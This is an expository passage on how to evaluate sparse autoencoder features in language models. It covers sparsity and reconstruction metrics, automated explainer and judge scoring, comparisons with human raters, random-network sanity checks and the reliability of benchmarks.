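"Loss with zeros" is the model's error when zeros replace the layer's activity. If the loss is 10 with zeros, 2.8 with the rebuilt activity and 2.5 with the original activity, the score is (10 − 2.8)/(10 − 2.5) = 0.96. Sparsity and reconstruction can both be measured without labels or readers, so they are human-agnostic.

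Researchers expected sparsity to produce readable features because of a theory about how networks store concepts. A layer may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so if only a few concepts apply to any one token. Each concept then has its own direction in the layer's activity, and a single neuron is hard to interpret because it contributes to many of these directions. If the theory is right, an autoencoder that has to rebuild the activity from very few features should find the concepts' directions. Sparsity also limits how much a reader has to examine. L0 counts the features she has to examine for one token, so it is like the path length in a decision tree, while the total number of features is like the size of the whole tree.

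But an autoencoder can be sparse and accurate without being informative. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory rebuild its input perfectly with one active feature per token. It would have a separate feature for every pattern of activity, like a dictionary with an entry for every possible sentence.

A milder version of this problem, called feature absorption, occurs in practice. Suppose a layer has one direction for "mammal" and another for "pig". A straightforward autoencoder would activate two features on the word "pig". Training can instead make the pig feature reconstruct both directions and keep the mammal feature inactive on pigs, which lowers L0 without making the reconstruction worse. But a reader who sees the mammal feature activate on dogs, horses and whales will label it "mammal" and wrongly expect it to activate on pigs. Optimising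 sparsity has made the feature harder to understand, much as minimising depth can make a tree's questions more convoluted.

### One model describes and another predicts

Automated description tries to measure readability more directly. Bills and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2023 for single neurons, and later researchers applied it to autoencoders:

1. Run a large collection of text through the language model and record where the feature is active.
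2. Show some of the active passages to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give only the description to a judge model, which predicts the feature's activity on other passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

For example, suppose the explainer describes a feature as "words for bodies of water", and the judge predicts its activity on a sentence of five words:

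| | The | river | burst | its | banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the two rows. To calculate it, we subtract each row's average (1.2 and 1), multiply the results word by word and add them up, which gives 14. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares:

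14 / √(12.8 × 20) = 14/16 = 0.875.

The description scores well, but not perfectly, because nothing in it would lead the judge to predict activity on "banks". A real test would use many passages.

This version, called simulation, takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a value for every token. Two other versions take less because the judge gives only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge decides whether each passage contains a token on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

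A feature that ranks high on one version of the automated score may rank much lower on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the versions on 100 features. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the simulation judge, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.38 with detection scores. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.31. These correlations only compare models' results with each other.

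The choice of passages also matters, as it did for Oikarinen and colleagues' descriptions of image neurons, because a description based on the strongest examples may fail on weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its scores on randomly chosen fragments of text and concluded that its high scores didn't depend on testing with the strongest examples.

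### A judge that learned from people

The program calculates a description score without human labels or opinions, but the score isn't human-agnostic in the way L0 is. The explainer has to write its description in human language, and both models learned from human-written text. A feature can score well only if a fairly short phrase describes it, so the argument from limited vocabulary applies here too. A feature corresponding to one of AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts would probably score low, even if a player could learn the concept from examples.

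The score is closer to a user study in which a language model replaces the participants. Step 3 is the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. Whether the result applies to people depends on how similar they are to the model as readers, and there are reasons to expect differences.

One problem is that language models can apply descriptions that require knowledge most readers lack. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responded to Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" (both meaning "in the") and to related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The description "Italian prepositional articles" passed the paper's automated test perfectly, but someone who knows no Italian couldn't use it to predict when the feature would be active.

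Another concern is that the same model may both write the explanations and judge them, as in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark. A model might interpret its own vague phrases more successfully than a person would. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that automated scores may miss what researchers learn by studying features directly.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that using one language model to explain another replaces one black box with another. The explanations also depend on the prompt and the collection of text. Their method, WeightLens, needs no explainer model. It works on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a whole step of the model's calculation. WeightLens uses the weights to find tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, keeps those that activate the feature when the model runs, and lists them as the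 description.

This works for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and for these the researchers report results at least as good as those of existing methods. But they used a language model to judge the descriptions. Removing the explainer makes it clearer where a description came from, but it remains open whether people find the description as useful as the judge's ratings suggest.

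### Comparisons with human raters

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, summarises a comparison of three autoencoder designs. People rated how interpretable the features were, and a language model predicted the features' activity from descriptions. Both methods found little difference between the designs. This is only weak evidence that the methods agree, because two unrelated measures could also both find little difference. Agreement on individual features would be stronger evidence.

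Liu and colleagues make such a comparison. Their program writes three descriptions of each feature: what text activates it, which words become more likely when it is amplified, and how the two are connected. In their example, words about cats activate a feature that makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely, so the third description is that mentions of cats lead the model towards affectionate language. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores this third description from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports the connection, and the pass mark is 4.

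Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated the same descriptions for 40 features, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Same pass decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score and first rater | 0.809 | 38 of 40 |
| Automatic score and second rater | 0.777 | 37 of 40 |
| First rater and second rater | 0.865 | 37 of 40 |

The automatic score agreed with each rater almost as well as the raters agreed with each other. Chance can't account for this. We calculate from the raters' published agreement statistics that two people who passed the same shares of features at random would have agreed on only about 57% of them. With 40 features, the score's true rate of agreement with either rater could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

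The comparison also gives some evidence that the score meets the hardest requirement for a proxy, which is to keep tracking people's judgement after optimisation. The program had revised its descriptions for up to ten rounds to improve their scores. Across the full set of 250 features, this raised the share that passed all of its tests from 8% to 80%. The score still agreed with the raters' judgements of the revised descriptions. But the program had optimised only the descriptions, and an autoencoder trained to produce high-scoring features could exploit the judge in other ways.

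The result doesn't show that automatic scores agree with people in general. The raters were specialists, who may look for the same things in a description as the researchers who designed the score. They judged whether a connection was plausible, and a reader can find a description plausible without being able to predict anything from it. The comparison also doesn't cover the more common score, which is based on predicting when a feature is active. Liu and colleagues chose features to cover low, middle and high scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would.

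The choice of judge matters too. When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the descriptions of the third kind from the full set, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.649 with DeepSeek's. The two models made the same pass decision 80.4% of the time, so replacing the judge would reverse about one decision in five. Part of the gap between this correlation and those with the human raters may come from the difference in samples, but only one of the judges was checked against human raters.

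### Features of a network that has learned nothing

If description scores show that researchers have found what a model learned, they should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on language models from the Pythia family that had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several versions without any learned calculations:

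- In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the trained weights.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.
- A third used the model's original random weights, from before its training began.

They also needed a control in which the score ought to fail, so they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with random noise, redrawn each time the token appeared. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions and test them with the fuzzing method.

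For the largest model tested, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were also more similar to each other than to the control on standard measures of reconstruction, except loss recovered. That measure means little for a random model, because its predictions are very poor with either its original activity or the reconstruction.

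The control suggests why random networks score so well. The word "river" always enters the model as the same list of numbers. Random layers scramble this list consistently, so the autoencoder can still find a feature that responds to "river". The explainer describes this feature correctly, and the judge predicts its activity easily. When the word enters as different noise each time, the activity is no longer linked to the word, and the high score disappears.

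Random layers can preserve sparsity for a similar reason. Suppose a token's activity consists of two concept directions, 3a + 2b. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 3(Wa) + 2(Wb), which still combines only two directions, though they are new ones. Real layers also contain steps other than matrix multiplication. In small artificial tests, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may even add to it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

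The features did differ in a way the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it tended to stay low. But entropy can't replace the description score, because it was consistently high in the control, where features had no stable connection to words.

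Despite this result, the score may be a good measure of how well someone could understand the "river" feature in a random network. The feature's description is accurate, and a person who reads it could predict when the feature will be active. But the score doesn't measure how well we understand the model, because a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned or uses. Heap and colleagues make a similar distinction, and say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

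Other tests have distinguished trained networks from random ones. In an earlier study of single-layer language models, description scores separated the two well, and Heap and colleagues found lower scores for the random versions of their smaller models. Autoencoders also extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on records of chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because particular words are rare and already correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

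A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some autoencoders, one part kept its random starting weights while the rest learned. These did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones when the researchers used five features at a time to detect a labelled concept. Another version, whose output directions could move only slightly from their random start, rebuilt the model's activity about as well as a fully trained autoencoder of the standard type. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, says the study also found that random baselines matched trained autoencoders on description scores.

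### Whether better scores mean more useful autoencoders

Designers of new autoencoders have mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this makes the autoencoders more useful. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. These included loss recovered, description scores, how well single features detect labelled concepts, how much absorption occurs, and whether changing a few features can alter one fact without affecting others. For example, an intervention should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

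The ranking by reconstruction didn't predict the other rankings. With fewer than 100 active features per token, a design called Matryoshka, which learns general and specific features together, ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. Yet it did best on five of the eight measures over most of the usual range of sparsity. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's predictions matched others on that criterion but did clearly worse on several of the benchmark's measures.

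The benchmark also shows that description scores can improve while other properties get worse. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, descriptions of individual features and reconstruction generally became more accurate. But absorption increased for every design, although only slightly for Matryoshka. A reader who wanted to understand the whole autoencoder therefore had sixteen times as many features to learn, and more of them had unexpected exceptions.

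These comparisons assume that the benchmark's measures are reliable. Chanin, who helped create the benchmark, audited six of its measures and found that two should not be used. One tests whether switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue, such as a person's gender when identifying their profession. The other tests whether switching off the features for one category leaves classifiers for the other categories unharmed. In some settings, both scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

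Chanin also tested measures on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, where he could check how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered those features. The first score had a correlation of 0.65 with recovery when he switched off 10 features, but −0.64 when he switched off 500. Even with 10, an ideal autoencoder made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The second score had almost no correlation with recovery when he switched off 10 features. Both scores were among the five measures that favoured Matryoshka, which weakens the case for that design. But Matryoshka also led on detecting concepts, on absorption and on changing single facts, so the general finding doesn't depend on these two scores alone.

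The description score did better on repeatability. Five runs on the same autoencoder gave an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between single runs is unlikely to be noise from the test itself. But when Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, each trained three times, the description score couldn't reliably separate them. Only seven of the 34 scores he calculated could, and four of those measured reconstruction. This may help explain why designers keep optimising reconstruction, which gives the clearest results even though it is little guide to how well people understand the features.

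A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could not check the description score against a known truth, because his artificial features have no names and an explainer has nothing to describe. Tests on people are one of the few ways to find out whether this score is valid, so the small number of such tests is a more serious gap here than for the other measures.

### Harder examples and effects on the output

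Researchers who use description scores have responded by making the tests stricter. One weakness of the ordinary test is that the inactive passages are random, so an overly broad description, such as "animals" for a feature that responds only to cats, can still score well.

Liu and colleagues therefore use examples that lie just outside the description. A language model reads the description and writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others on nearby subjects that shouldn't. The program runs both through the real model and combines the share of correct activations, A, with the share of correct non-activations, B:

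input score = 2AB / (A + B).

If a description has an A of 0.9 and a B of 0.6, it scores 1.08/1.5 = 0.72, which is lower than the simple average of 0.75. To pass, it needs at least 0.8 on both. If a cat feature were described as "animals", prompts about dogs and horses would not activate it, so A would be low. If it were described as "cats", prompts about dogs would test whether it also activates for other animals. The feature's activity determines the result, so the judge has less influence than in detection or fuzzing. But a language model still chooses the nearby subjects, and it may miss important exceptions, such as a mammal feature's failure to activate for pigs.

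The random-network result calls for a different remedy, because the descriptions in that experiment were often correct but had no connection to what the model does. Liu and colleagues measure this connection by amplifying a feature and recording which tokens become more or less likely. A description's score rises with the promoted tokens it covers and falls with any suppressed tokens it wrongly includes. For example, if amplifying the cat feature raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1, the description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 points but also includes "fierce", so it loses 1/6 and scores 0.67.

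What activates a feature is often a poor guide to its effect on the text. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both, Liu and colleagues classified the two as having the same meaning in only 29%. In 64%, the two were different but related. For example, one feature was active on mentions of tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. The researchers found no connection in the remaining 7%, including a feature that responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact shares are uncertain, because a language model helped to classify the features and the two human raters agreed on only 70% of the 40 they classified. But even roughly correct shares would show that the two descriptions often differ.

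Descriptions of both what activates a feature and how it affects the text also helped with choosing features that steer a model towards a given subject when amplified. On 500 test cases, selecting features using these descriptions improved the overall results by 23% compared with no selection. Language models scored this task too, so the result is evidence that the descriptions are useful to an automated system. A comparable test for people would give them the descriptions and ask them to predict when a feature will be active and how amplifying it will change the text.
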